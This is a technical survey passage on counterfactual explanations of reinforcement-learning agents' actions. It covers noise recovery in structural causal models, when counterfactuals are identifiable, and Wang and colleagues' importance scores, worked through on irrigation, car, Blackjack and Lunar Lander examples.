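*Consistency of Causal Inference under the Additive Noise Model* (Kpotufe, Sgouritsa and colleagues, 2013) compared training residuals with held-out residuals on a related task, deciding which of two variables causes the other. When the regression was too flexible, results based on training residuals varied widely between samples, while those based on held-out residuals stayed stable. When the regression was well tuned, using all the data both to fit it and to compute the residuals worked better because each step had more examples.

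For an agent's logs, it makes sense to hold out whole trajectories, since neighbouring days in a trajectory resemble each other. The analyst can divide the trajectories into ten groups and fit the equations ten times, leaving out a different group each time. Every logged decision then has a residual from equations fitted without it. To explain a decision, the analyst should use the same fitted function for both predictions in the formula. Otherwise the difference between the predictions would include the difference between two fitted functions.

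### Uncertainty about the equations

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect SCM will bias the importance scores, and they suggest reporting a confidence level with each score. This would require separating randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty) from the analyst's uncertainty about the model (epistemic uncertainty). They leave the problem to future work.

Additive noise makes part of this separation straightforward. As Han and colleagues point out, once the equations are fixed, a fully observed case determines its own noise and therefore a single counterfactual. Subtracting each equation's prediction from the observed value gives the noise. Any remaining spread in the counterfactual comes from uncertainty about the model. One way to estimate this uncertainty is to refit the equations on many random resamples of the trajectories and see how much the counterfactual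 varies.

Karimi and colleagues instead use a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a probability distribution over possible functions. The uncertainty in the counterfactual is the uncertainty in the difference $f(\mathrm{pa}') - f(\mathrm{pa})$. If each of the two predictions has a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, as they might for two similar states, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.32. Treating the errors as independent would give 1.41.

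Sinnott and colleagues therefore insist on drawing both predictions from the same sampled function. Karimi and colleagues' variance formula adds the two uncertainties as if they were independent, so it gives a nonzero uncertainty even when nothing changes and the answer must be the logged value. Their Gaussian-process recommendations worked every time in the loan simulation with the linear classifier, but they included a safety margin and required larger changes than the regressions did, so the success rate doesn't directly measure how accurate the counterfactuals were.

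These methods measure uncertainty only among models with the assumed kind of noise. Sinnott and colleagues tested this on an outcome with ordered categories. When the model assumed the correct noise mechanism, its 90% intervals contained the true counterfactual probability 89.6% of the time. When it assumed the wrong mechanism, the figure fell to 51%, and the intervals were no wider.

### Averaging when several noise values fit

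Sometimes the log does not pin the noise down to one value. A yes-or-no outcome usually narrows it only to a range, as *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) illustrates with a variable that depends on whether a random number falls below a threshold. A missing log entry can have the same effect. For these cases, Wang and colleagues propose averaging the counterfactual over the possible noise values:

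$$E[V' \mid e] = \sum_u p(u \mid e)\, v'(u)$$

Here $e$ is the evidence from the logged case, and $v'(u)$ is the counterfactual value if the noise was $u$. The weights must come from $p(u \mid e)$, because using the general distribution $p(u)$ would skip abduction.

Suppose the log for the irrigation day lacks the previous day's water, and the analyst knows only that it was 0.50 or 0.80, with equal probability. The crop's bonus was then either 0.0114 or 0.0101. If the agent poured 0.50, raising the humidity to 0.22 would have increased the crop's weight by about 0.0007. If it poured 0.80, the field was already slightly too wet, and the extra humidity would have reduced the weight by about 0.0003. The average is an increase of about 0.0002, which is smaller in magnitude than either effect and hides the possibility that the weight would have fallen. Reporting both effects along with their average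 would avoid this.

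## Why logs alone cannot settle a counterfactual

Subtracting a regression's prediction from the observed outcome gives a single noise value because the analyst has assumed that the noise is additive. Without this assumption or a similar one, two SCMs can share a causal graph and generate identical data, yet give different counterfactuals. Vishnubhatla and colleagues attribute this difference to missing information: a log records how often each outcome occurs for given values of the parents, but not which noise value produced which outcome.

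### Two mechanisms behind the same data

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman give a very small example. A variable $T$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of $T$. When $T = 1$, the outcome is $Y = U$. When $T = 0$, there are two candidate mechanisms:

$$\text{shift: } Y = U - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{mirror: } Y = -U$$

Under either mechanism, $Y$ is uniform between −1 and 0 when $T = 0$ and between 0 and 1 when $T = 1$, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them.

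Suppose a log records $T = 0$ and $Y = -0.3$, and we want to know what $Y$ would have been if $T$ had been 1. Under the shift mechanism, the noise was 0.7, so $Y$ would have been 0.7. Under the mirror mechanism, the noise was 0.3, so $Y$ would have been 0.3. For a general logged value $y$, the answers are $1 + y$ and $-y$, which agree only at $y = -0.5$. They differ by 0.5 on average, which is half the range of $Y$ when $T = 1$.

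None of the usual problems arise here, since the graph is known, there is no hidden common cause, and $T$ varies at random, as in an ideal experiment. Both mechanisms are also invertible, meaning that for a fixed $T$, each value of $Y$ corresponds to exactly one noise value. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) proves that if every equation in a model is invertible in this sense, an analyst can recover all the noise values by working through the variables in causal order. However, the accuracy of the recovered values depends on the accuracy of the equations.

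The shift mechanism, $Y = (T - 1) + U$, has additive noise, but the mirror mechanism doesn't, because it adds $U$ when $T = 1$ and subtracts it when $T = 0$. For both mechanisms, a regression predicts −0.5 for $T = 0$ and 0.5 for $T = 1$. The logged value of −0.3 at $T = 0$ has a residual of 0.2, and adding this to 0.5 gives a counterfactual of 0.7 for $T = 1$.

The residuals are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 whether $T$ is 0 or 1, as additive noise requires. If the mirror mechanism had produced the data, the residuals would still pass every test of additivity, but the additive model's counterfactual would be wrong. Such tests can therefore rule out additive noise but cannot establish it.

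The irrigated field has the same problem. The crop's daily bonus is uniform between 0 and 0.03. Suppose it comes from warmth, which helps the crop in dry air but encourages mould in damp air, so that the bonus is $U$ up to a humidity of 0.2 and $0.03 - U$ above it. The logs would have the same distribution as under the additive model. On the irrigation day, the humidity was 0.12 and the bonus was 0.0114. At a humidity of 0.22, the same warmth would have given a bonus of 0.0186. The crop would then have weighed 0.4479, and the agent would have poured 0.614 units of water, whereas the additive model gives 0.4407 and 0.606. The effect of humidity on the crop's weight would be more than ten times what the additive model gives.

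Field experiments would not help, since nobody can repeat the same day at a different humidity. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) notes that the statistician Philip Dawid considered counterfactual reasoning unscientific because it cannot be falsified.

### When all the models that fit agree

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman call a class of models counterfactually identifiable if all its models that fit the observed distribution give the same answer to every counterfactual question. Additive models form such a class, but invertible models don't, because they include both the shift and mirror mechanisms. Identifiability doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the true mechanism may lie outside the class.

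Two models can give the same answer to every counterfactual even if they assign different noise values to the same case. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, compare the mechanisms $X = \mathrm{Pa} + U$ and $X = \mathrm{Pa} + 1 - U$, where the parent is 0 or 1 and the noise is again uniform between 0 and 1. For a logged case with $\mathrm{Pa} = 0$ and $X = 0.8$, the noise value is 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second. Under both models, $X$ would have been 1.8 if $\mathrm{Pa}$ had been 1.

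The two models label the noise differently but give the same counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, prove that two invertible mechanisms produce the same counterfactuals exactly when some invertible function $g$ converts the noise values of one into those of the other, and $g$ is the same for all parent values. For the two models above, $g(u) = 1 - u$. Converting between the shift and mirror mechanisms would require $g(u) = u$ when $T = 1$ and $g(u) = 1 - u$ when $T = 0$, so no single $g$ works and their counterfactuals differ.

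### Noise that always pushes the same way

A class much wider than additive noise is also identifiable. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues state the theorem for a single numerical outcome with a single noise term and a known causal graph. It has two conditions:

- The noise is independent of the parents.
- The outcome strictly increases with the noise at every parent value, or strictly decreases with it at every parent value.

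Lu and colleagues first proved a version of this in 2020, in work on generating extra experience for reinforcement learning agents. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's proof also assumes that the mechanism is differentiable and that the outcome has a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution. The mirror mechanism violates the result's second condition, because $Y$ rises with the noise when $T = 1$ and falls with it when $T = 0$.

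The theorem holds because the noise determines an outcome's rank. Let $F_{\mathrm{pa}}(v)$ be the proportion of cases with parents $\mathrm{pa}$ whose outcome is at most $v$. If the outcome increases with the noise, then it is at most $v = f(\mathrm{pa}, u)$ exactly when the noise is at most $u$:

$$F_{\mathrm{pa}}(v) = P\left(f(\mathrm{pa}, U) \le f(\mathrm{pa}, u)\right) = P(U \le u)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the parents, because the noise is independent of them. A case therefore keeps its rank when its parents change, and the counterfactual is the value with the same rank under the new parents:

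$$v' = F_{\mathrm{pa}'}^{-1}\left(F_{\mathrm{pa}}(v)\right)$$

If the outcome decreases with the noise, the rank is $P(U \ge u)$, which doesn't depend on the parents either, so the formula is the same. Both distributions come from the data, so every monotone model that fits gives this answer. In the small example, −0.3 is higher than 70% of the outcomes with $T = 0$, and the value higher than 70% of the outcomes with $T = 1$ is 0.7.

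Monotonicity means that the crop would keep the same percentile rank in damper air. A bonus of 0.0114 is better than 38% of possible bonuses, so the crop would also have done better than 38% of comparable crops in damper air. The mould example breaks this rule by moving the crop to the 62nd percentile.

An analyst cannot use logs to refute monotonicity in the noise when the outcome is continuous. The noise can always be defined as the outcome's rank, $F_{\mathrm{pa}}(v)$, which is uniform and independent of the parents by construction. The resulting model is monotone and fits the data perfectly, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the mechanism. Additive noise is a stronger assumption that can be tested against logs, because it requires the residuals to have the same distribution at all parent values.

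Three common kinds of model satisfy the theorem when their noise is independent of the parents:

| Model | Equation | Counterfactual value |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $v = f(\mathrm{pa}) + u$ | $v + f(\mathrm{pa}') - f(\mathrm{pa})$ |
| Location-scale | $v = l(\mathrm{pa}) + s(\mathrm{pa})\,u$, with $s > 0$ | $l(\mathrm{pa}') + \frac{s(\mathrm{pa}')}{s(\mathrm{pa})}\left[v - l(\mathrm{pa})\right]$ |
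| Post-nonlinear | $v = h(g(\mathrm{pa}) + u)$, with $h$ continuous and invertible | $h\left(h^{-1}(v) + g(\mathrm{pa}') - g(\mathrm{pa})\right)$ |

A location-scale model lets the parents change the size of the noise's effect. If luck matters twice as much in damp air, a crop 0.01 above its expected weight in dry air would have been 0.02 above it in damp air. The scale $s$ has to stay positive, since a scale of −1 at $T = 0$ would bring the mirror mechanism into the class. A post-nonlinear model passes the sum of signal and noise through a fixed curve. With an exponential curve, for example, the noise multiplies the outcome instead of adding to it. (A later section covers how to fit these wider classes.)

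Sometimes the physics of a system supports monotonicity. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues apply the theorem to video players, which choose a bitrate for each few seconds of video. Download speeds recorded under one rule for choosing bitrates may not be a reliable test of another rule, because the bitrate affects the speed. The noise is the capacity of the slowest link in the network, and more capacity means a faster download at any bitrate. They tested the method in a simulator, where they knew the true counterfactuals. Using only the moments when the player had picked its bitrate at random, they got a mean squared error that was 4.1% of the error from replaying the recorded speeds unchanged. The random choices were necessary because network conditions normally influence both the bitrate and the speed, which would violate the independence condition.

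The theorem is of little use when the agent chooses between two actions, because noise values can match actions one-to-one in increasing order only if each action's probability is the same in every state.

### Using a recorded cause of the noise

An analyst can sometimes rule out a mirror-like mechanism with an extra variable that affects the noise. Suppose the log for the small example also includes a variable $Z$, and high values of $Z$ make high values of $U$ more likely. When $Z$ is high and $T = 1$, the outcome tends to be close to 1 under both mechanisms. When $Z$ is high and $T = 0$, it tends to be close to 0 under the shift mechanism and close to −1 under the mirror mechanism, so the two mechanisms predict different data.

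For the crop, the date could play this role if the season affects the day's growth only through warmth. In midsummer, the residuals would then be mostly positive on dry days. If they were mostly negative on damp days, warmth would have opposite effects in dry and damp air, and the additive model would be wrong.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues have a theorem for this situation that requires an invertible mechanism but not a monotone one. It also covers outcomes with several dimensions. For an outcome and a noise term with $d$ dimensions each, it assumes that:

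- the noise is independent of the parents among cases with the same $Z$;
- the mechanism and its inverse stretch or compress volumes by amounts that vary smoothly with the parents;
- for every noise value $u$, there are $d + 1$ values of $Z$ at which the vectors made up of the noise density at $u$ and its gradient are linearly independent.

The last condition requires $Z$ to change the noise distribution in enough different ways to expose any relabelling that depends on the parents. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) also uses such covariates to identify counterfactuals and to test a proposed class of mechanisms.

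Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their theorem on ellipses. The noise was the pair of numbers that define an ellipse's shape, the parent was an angle, and the outcome was the point on the ellipse at that angle. The task was to draw the whole ellipse from one point. Both the shape and the angle depended on a recorded variable $Z$. A model that used $Z$ as the theorem prescribes had an average error of 1%, while two models that ignored the causal structure had errors above 6,500%.

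Removing the dependence on $Z$ doesn't make the task easier. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that the same kind of invertible network failed, with an error of 607%, when the angle was independent of the shape. Independence removes confounding, but also the information that distinguished the right mechanism from its alternatives.

### Several hidden causes at once

The theorem about monotone noise covers a single noise term. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when a variable's unobserved causes do not combine into a single number, logs cannot determine the counterfactuals without further assumptions about the mechanism.

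Their argument starts with two independent noise terms, each with a standard normal distribution. If we plot many pairs of values as points on a plane, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Let $f$ be the true mechanism, divide the parent values into two groups, $A$ and $B$, and define another mechanism that rotates the noise by $R$ in group $B$:

$$f'(\mathrm{pa}, u) = \begin{cases} f(\mathrm{pa}, u) & \text{if } \mathrm{pa} \in A \\ f(\mathrm{pa}, R(u)) & \text{if } \mathrm{pa} \in B \end{cases}$$

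The rotation leaves the distribution of the noise unchanged, so $f$ and $f'$ fit any log equally well. But they generally predict different outcomes for a case in $A$ if its parents had been in $B$. The predictions match for every rotation only if rotating the noise never affects the outcome, in which case a single noise term would have been enough. The same problem arises with a different noise distribution, because an analyst can convert it to a normal one first.

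Logs can leave a counterfactual unsettled even when the outcome is a single number. Suppose the crop's bonus depends only on warmth in dry air and only on carbon dioxide in damp air, and the two causes are independent and equally variable. This amounts to a quarter turn of the noise. The logs look the same as with one additive bonus, but the bonus of 0.0114 on the dry irrigation day gives no information about the carbon dioxide. Had the humidity been 0.22, the crop could have weighed anything from 0.429 to 0.459, and the agent could have poured anything from 0.594 to 0.626. The additive model puts the amount poured at 0.606, with no uncertainty.

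If the outcome is a vector with additive noise, computing $u = v - f(\mathrm{pa})$ still recovers every component of the noise. Weaker assumptions are harder to justify. *CEPAE* (2026), which presents a method for counterfactual time series, concedes that the impossibility result applies to it but argues that small errors may be tolerable in practice, depending on the application. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose estimating a worst-case error without knowing the true counterfactuals, by searching for the model that fits equally well but whose counterfactuals differ most from the original model's.

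### Vector outcomes

Some state features share hidden causes. A gust of wind, for instance, may change both the position and the tilt of a spacecraft. An analyst can treat such features as one vector with vector noise, but then has to replace monotonicity with a condition that is defined in several dimensions. Two papers from 2025 propose different replacements.

Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, first extend the idea of relabelling noise from one equation to a whole SCM. Two models without cycles are exogenously isomorphic if they share a causal order and there is an invertible function $h_i$ for each exogenous variable such that

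$$f_i^{(2)}\left(v, h_i(u_i)\right) = f_i^{(1)}(v, u_i)$$

for all values $v$ of the endogenous variables and almost every noise value $u_i$. The functions $h_i$ must also convert the joint noise distribution of one model into that of the other. Chen and Du prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual statement, including statements that combine several different interventions. An analyst therefore has to recover the noise only up to relabelling.

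They then show that all models with the following properties are exogenously isomorphic:

- They have the same known causal order.
- Their exogenous variables are independent of one another, although the components of a single vector of noise may depend on each other.
- They produce the same observed distribution, which has a strictly positive density.
- Each mechanism is triangular and monotone. The first component of an outcome depends on the first noise component, the second on the first two, and so on. Each outcome component is strictly monotone in the noise component with the same number, in a direction that never changes.

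The proof matches quantiles one component at a time. It matches the first component as in the scalar case, then the second among cases with the same first component, and so on. The result depends on the order of the components, which the analyst has to know.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues avoid choosing an order by using optimal transport, which finds the way of moving one distribution onto another that minimises the average squared distance. Their method treats the mechanism as a flow that carries noise values to outcomes. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst runs the flow backwards from the logged outcome with the logged parents, then forwards with the new parents. Their theorem assumes that:

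- the outcome and the noise have the same number of dimensions;
- the noise is independent of the parents and uniform on a unit cube;
- the noise and the outcome, given its parents, have densities bounded above and away from zero on bounded, open, convex regions;
- the mechanism is the optimal-transport map from the noise to the outcome.

Under these conditions, the observed distribution determines the mechanism. The mechanism is monotone in the noise, meaning that for any two noise values, the inner product of the change in noise and the change in outcome is never negative. The theorem states that the counterfactual map from logged to altered outcomes is also monotone. However, the proof uses a weighted inner product, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues note that ordinary monotonicity needs an extra condition.

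In one dimension, component-by-component matching and optimal transport give the same answer, but De Lara and Ganassali show that they generally differ in higher dimensions. Suppose we measure a plant's weight and height as deviations from their expected values, in standard deviations. In dry air, they are independent and normally distributed. In damp air, they are still normal but have a correlation of 0.6. On a dry day, a plant has a weight deviation of 1 and a height deviation of 0. What would these deviations have been in damp air?

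| Method | Weight | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Match weight, then height | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Match height, then weight | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Optimal transport from standard normal noise | 0.95 | 0.32 |

All three methods reproduce the data in both conditions. Choosing among them requires knowing how the hidden causes act on the plant.

Optimal transport also depends on the noise distribution from which it starts. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues argue that they can choose a uniform distribution without loss of generality, because an analyst can convert any other suitable distribution into it. But De Lara and Ganassali point out that composing two optimal-transport maps does not usually give another optimal-transport map. Starting from a different noise distribution can therefore produce different counterfactuals, a problem that *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* also identifies. Applying optimal transport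 directly between the outcome distributions avoids this choice, but then changing the humidity from 0.1 to 0.3 in one step can give a different answer from going through 0.2, which cannot happen in an invertible SCM.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on the ellipses, with the angle independent of the shape. Its error was 0.76%, compared with 2.3% for a similar flow without optimal transport, so optimal transport accounts for only a small part of the improvement on the earlier 607%. In their data, each coordinate of a point equals one noise component multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the angle, so matching the quantiles of each coordinate separately would also have given the correct answer. The test therefore doesn't show whether optimal transport is the right choice for vectors in general.

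## From recovered noise to an explanation of one action

With an equation for every variable and a noise value for every equation, the analyst can calculate scores that explain an action. Wang and colleagues define three scores, which measure the change in the action, the change in the action's Q-value, and the effect of a state or action from an earlier step.

### The change in the action

For feature $i$ of the state at time $t$, the action-based importance score is

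$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{\left|A_t\left(s_t^{(i)} + \delta\right) - a_t\right|}{\delta}$$

Here $a_t$ is the logged action, and $A_t(s_t^{(i)} + \delta)$ is the counterfactual action after raising the feature by $\delta$ and keeping all the noise values the same. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues report the average of the scores for an increase and a decrease of the same size.

The scores for all the features form an importance vector. Wang and colleagues give the example of telling a user that humidity, crop weight and radiation had impacts of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on today's irrigation. These invented numbers add up to 1, but the formula doesn't require real scores to. The scores also depend on units. If the log gave humidity as a percentage instead of a fraction, its score would be a hundred times smaller, so an analyst has to put the features on a common scale before ranking them.

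### A worked example

Wang and colleagues compare their score with saliency in a one-step model with three state features. A fourth variable, $V_p$, affects the third feature, but the policy does not read it. The equations are

$$S_2 = c_{12} S_1 + U_2 \qquad S_3 = c_p V_p + U_3$$

$$A = c_1 S_1 + c_2 S_2^2 + c_3 S_3 + U_a$$

with $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = -2$, $c_3 = 3$, $c_{12} = 2$ and $c_p = -1$. In the logged case, $s_1 = 0.50$ and $s_2 = 0.86$. Abduction gives $u_2 = 0.86 - 2 \times 0.50 = -0.14$.

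Now raise $S_1$ by $\delta$. On the direct path, $S_1 \to A$, the action rises by $\delta$. On the indirect path, $S_1 \to S_2 \to A$, the second feature becomes $0.86 + 2\delta$, which changes the action by

$$-2\left[(0.86 + 2\delta)^2 - 0.86^2\right] = -6.88\,\delta - 8\,\delta^2$$

The total change is $-5.88\,\delta - 8\,\delta^2$, so the score for a positive $\delta$ is $5.88 + 8\delta$. Saliency holds $S_2$ at 0.86 and counts only the direct path, so its score is 1.

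The noise $u_2$ matters because the effect of $S_2$ on the action depends on where $S_2$ starts. With $u_2 = 0$, $S_2$ would have started at 1.00, and the score would have been $7 + 8\delta$. Averaging the change in the action over all values of $U_2$ also gives $7 + 8\delta$, because the noise has a mean of zero. Abduction therefore accounts for the difference between 7 and 5.88 in this case.

| Variable | Causal score | Saliency score |
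|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | $5.88 + 8\delta$ | $1$ |
| $S_2$ | $3.44 + 2\delta$ | $3.44 + 2\delta$ |
| $S_3$ | $3$ | $3$ |
| $V_p$ | $3$ | none |

For small $\delta$, the causal score ranks $S_1$ first and saliency ranks it last. They also disagree on the direction of the effect. Raising $S_1$ alone would increase the action, but raising it and letting $S_2$ respond would reduce the action. Taking the absolute value removes this information, so it would be better to report the signs as well.

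Both the preprint and the journal version give the logged action as 3.83. The equations give $0.50 - 1.48 - 2.64 - 0.23 = -3.85$, which matches apart from rounding and the minus sign missing from the published value. The missing sign does not affect the scores, because the recovered value of $u_a$ cancels.

### Scores for the irrigated field

Wang and colleagues report two advantages of their method over saliency on the irrigation day, when humidity was 0.12 and the agent poured 0.67 units of water. Their method scores rainfall, which is not an input to the policy. It also scores humidity and radiation higher than saliency does, which they attribute to the crop's response making the action change "more drastically".

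They compute these scores from fitted neural networks and do not compare them with the scores from the true equations. They print those equations, so a reader can make the comparison. The table uses $\delta = 0.1$, averages increases and decreases, and again covers the case where the agent poured 0.50 the day before.

| Feature | True causal score | True saliency score |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 2.07 | 2.11 |
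| Crop weight | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Humidity | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Rainfall | 0.42 | none |

The rainfall score supports the first advantage. Rain raises humidity by 0.7 per unit, so its score is about 0.7 times that of humidity. The second advantage disappears on this day because the crop's response partly offsets the direct effects of humidity and radiation, making their causal scores slightly lower than their saliency scores.

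The comparison for humidity would reverse if the agent had poured more than about 0.74 the day before, leaving the field too wet. But for any amount it could have poured, the causal score for humidity would be between about 5% lower and 3% higher than saliency. A larger gap in the fitted scores would come from errors in the regressions.

### When the action stays the same

In the car experiment, the action can take only two values, full acceleration and full braking. The car starts from rest and has to stop at the goal as soon as possible. With top speed $v_{\max}$ and maximum acceleration $e_{\max}$, the distance needed to stop from top speed is $v_{\max}^2/(2e_{\max})$. The sensible rule is therefore

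$$A_t = \begin{cases} e_{\max} & \text{if } D_t > v_{\max}^2/(2e_{\max}) \\ -e_{\max} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal. The preprint and the journal version both print the inequality the other way round, which would make the car brake far from the goal and accelerate close to it. Wang and colleagues' own description, in which the car accelerates up to a critical point and then brakes, matches the rule above.

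The scores for the distance to the goal and the distance from the start, $X_t$, both peak at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around the switch to braking. The score for the previous step's distance from the start follows the same curve, shifted by one step. The scores for the current velocity and for the previous step's velocity, acceleration and distance to the goal are zero throughout.

Saliency would give $X_t$ a score of zero at every step, because the policy takes only $D_t$ as input. Wang and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of their method, because the car's position determines its distance to the goal. Their argument depends on drawing an arrow from $X_t$ to $D_t$, and a later section considers whether such arrows are legitimate.

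The zero scores have different explanations. The current velocity doesn't influence the current action, because the rule uses the fixed top speed instead. The previous velocity does influence it, because it helps determine the car's present position. Its score is presumably zero because a small change in speed moves the car too little in one step to carry it across the threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a zero can mean either that no causal path exists or that the change was too small to alter the action.

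A feature can also score zero because another feature would have produced the same action. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a vehicle at a junction with a road sign. The vehicle turns right if the sign points right or gives the distance to its destination as 10 miles, and otherwise picks a direction at random. When the sign does both, changing either feature alone leaves the turn unchanged, so both would score zero.

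Beechey and colleagues avoid this problem with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. The method averages how much each feature adds to the probability of turning right, across every order in which the vehicle could observe the features. Here the direction and the distance each get 0.25, which together account for the rise in probability from 0.5, when the vehicle observes neither feature, to 1, when it observes both.

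### The change in the Q-value

For cases in which the action does not change, Wang and colleagues define a second score:

$${}^{Q}w_t^{(i)} = \frac{\left|Q_\pi(s', a') - Q_\pi(s_t, a_t)\right|}{\delta}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the counterfactual state and action. The score can register a change in how good the situation is for the agent even if the agent would have acted in the same way.

They compare the two scores in Blackjack, where a player tries to get close to a total of 21 without exceeding it. The state consists of the player's total, whether the player has an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card. The player either draws a card or sticks, which ends the game. Wang and colleagues change the total or the dealer's card by one point, or switch the ace on or off. (Blackjack also breaks the additive-noise assumption, as the next section explains.)

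In the game Wang and colleagues present, the action-based score for the player's total is zero at most steps. The zeros are correct in a narrow sense, since one more or one fewer point would not have changed what the player did. Wang and colleagues find the Q-value score more reasonable here because the total is intuitively crucial to the decision.

Every feature's Q-value score is highest at the first step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the first state being the closest to the policy's decision boundary, where a small change can switch the action. This would explain a high action-based score, but it is a weak explanation for a high Q-value score. Close to the boundary, drawing and sticking are worth nearly the same, so switching between them has little effect on the Q-value.

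Wang and colleagues give an example of their own in which the Q-value score ranks the wrong feature first. There are two features, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and an action $a$, all between −1 and 1. The task lasts one step, so the Q-value is simply the reward:

$$R = 100\,S_2 + a\,S_1$$

The best policy is to choose $a = -1$ when $S_1$ is negative and $a = 1$ otherwise, so the action does not depend on $S_2$. Yet $S_2$ has a Q-value score of 100, while $S_1$ has a score of at most 1.

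The action-based score identifies $S_1$ as more important only when $S_1$ is close enough to zero for the change to reverse the action, not in any state, as Wang and colleagues say. At $S_1 = 0.5$ with $\delta = 0.1$, both features have an action-based score of zero.

The Q-value score can also miss the moment at which $S_1$ matters most. If we raise $S_1$ from −0.05 to 0.05, the action switches from −1 to 1, but $aS_1$ is 0.05 both before and after. The Q-value score is therefore zero, although the action-based score is 20. Keeping the old action would have lowered the reward by 0.1, and switching the action makes up that loss.

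The problem arises because a Q-value forecasts reward, and a feature can affect the forecast without affecting the choice. In Wang and colleagues' irrigation example, pests reduce the harvest but do not change how much the agent waters. Beechey and colleagues therefore explain an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and predictions of those outcomes separately. Suppose their vehicle follows the direction on the sign, and both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The direction then explains the turn without affecting the length of the journey, while the printed distance helps predict that length without affecting the turn.

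Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default, with the Q-value score as a supplement. For a choice between two actions, an analyst could instead measure the change in the gap between their Q-values. In the example, the gap is $(100S_2 + S_1) - (100S_2 - S_1) = 2S_1$. The irrelevant feature, $S_2$, cancels, and the gap changes with $S_1$ even when the action stays the same.

### Earlier states and actions

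The temporal score measures how a past state or action affected the present action. To compute it, Wang and colleagues place copies of the causal model one after another, one for each time step, and connect them with the transition arrows. The analyst changes a feature at an earlier time $\tau$ and runs the equations forward to time $t$, adding each step's own residual along the way. The score is

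$$w_{t}^{\tau,(i)} = \frac{\left|A_t\left(s_\tau^{(i)} + \delta\right) - a_t\right|}{\delta}$$

with a similar formula for a past action and a Q-value version of both.

In the irrigated field, yesterday's water affects today's water only through the crop's weight. If the agent had poured 0.60 yesterday instead of 0.50, the crop would have weighed 0.0009 more today, and the agent would have poured 0.0011 more. The score, averaged over an increase and a decrease, is about 0.014. Yesterday's humidity has a much larger effect because three tenths of it carries over to today, which by itself gives a score of about $0.3 \times 0.59 = 0.18$.

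Wang and colleagues illustrate the Q-value version of the temporal score with a chain of Blackjack steps. Changing the player's total has about the same effect on the fourth decision at any earlier step, and so does changing the dealer's card. This makes sense, since an extra point in the total carries forward and the dealer's card stays the same throughout the game.

Past actions closer to the fourth step get higher scores. Wang and colleagues comment that older actions should generally matter less. But a card drawn at the first step stays in the hand, just as one drawn at the third does, so the rise could instead reflect the values of the cards drawn.

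The scores for past actions also have a more basic problem. Sticking ends the game, so a player who reaches a fourth decision must have drawn at every earlier step. To score one of those draws, the chained model has to replace it with sticking, the only alternative, and then continue a game that would already have ended.

A single temporal score combines the effects of every causal path from the past to the present. Some paths may run through the environment alone and others through the agent's later choices, and their effects may cancel. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) decomposes the total counterfactual effect of replacing one logged action with another. One of its tools keeps the original action as logged but sets a later action to what it would have been after the replacement. This can isolate the part of the effect that passes through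 the later choice.

### Three phases of a landing

Lunar Lander is the most complex of the four experiments. The agent controls a spacecraft by firing its main, left or right engine, or by doing nothing. The state has eight features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, angular speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground.

Wang and colleagues plot the scores over one landing, find three peaks and interpret them as three phases:

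| Phase | Approximate steps | What the agent does | Features that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 0–70 | falls while correcting its initial sideways motion | angle, angular speed, horizontal speed |
| Adjusting | 70–170 | fires the main engine to slow its descent | vertical speed |
| Touchdown | 170 to the end | steadies itself on the ground | horizontal position and speed |

These descriptions are plausible, but Wang and colleagues chose them after seeing the peaks. They also say that horizontal position and speed matter in the touchdown phase because a change in either would probably make the craft miss the landing zone. This explains why those features matter for success, but not why the agent fired a particular engine.

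Wang and colleagues do not say which score the plot shows. As with the car, the peaks mean they must have used something other than a linear equation for the action, such as the trained policy or its Q-values.

The causal scores are mostly similar to the saliency scores and differ only for the craft's positions and angle. These features affect whether the legs touch the ground, which affects the action. The causal score for the angle is higher, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the agent actively manages its landing angle. This difference depends on the equations for leg contact, which is a binary variable that a straight line models poorly.

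The previous step's features score close to the current ones because little changes in one short step. In the adjusting phase, however, the previous angle generally scores higher than the current one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a change in angle has a cascading effect on the rest of the path.

All four experiments are demonstrations on selected trajectories. Wang and colleagues compare their scores with saliency maps and judge the scores by whether they make sense. They do not compare the scores with true values or test whether the explanations help people. They list benchmarks and human evaluations as future work.

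*CausalXRL* includes both kinds of evaluation, though for a different type of explanation. Its causal models predicted a Lunar Lander agent's actions with 88.7% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for a decision tree and 81.3% for a linear model. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the decision tree was more accurate, at 94.1% compared with 91.4% for the causal models.

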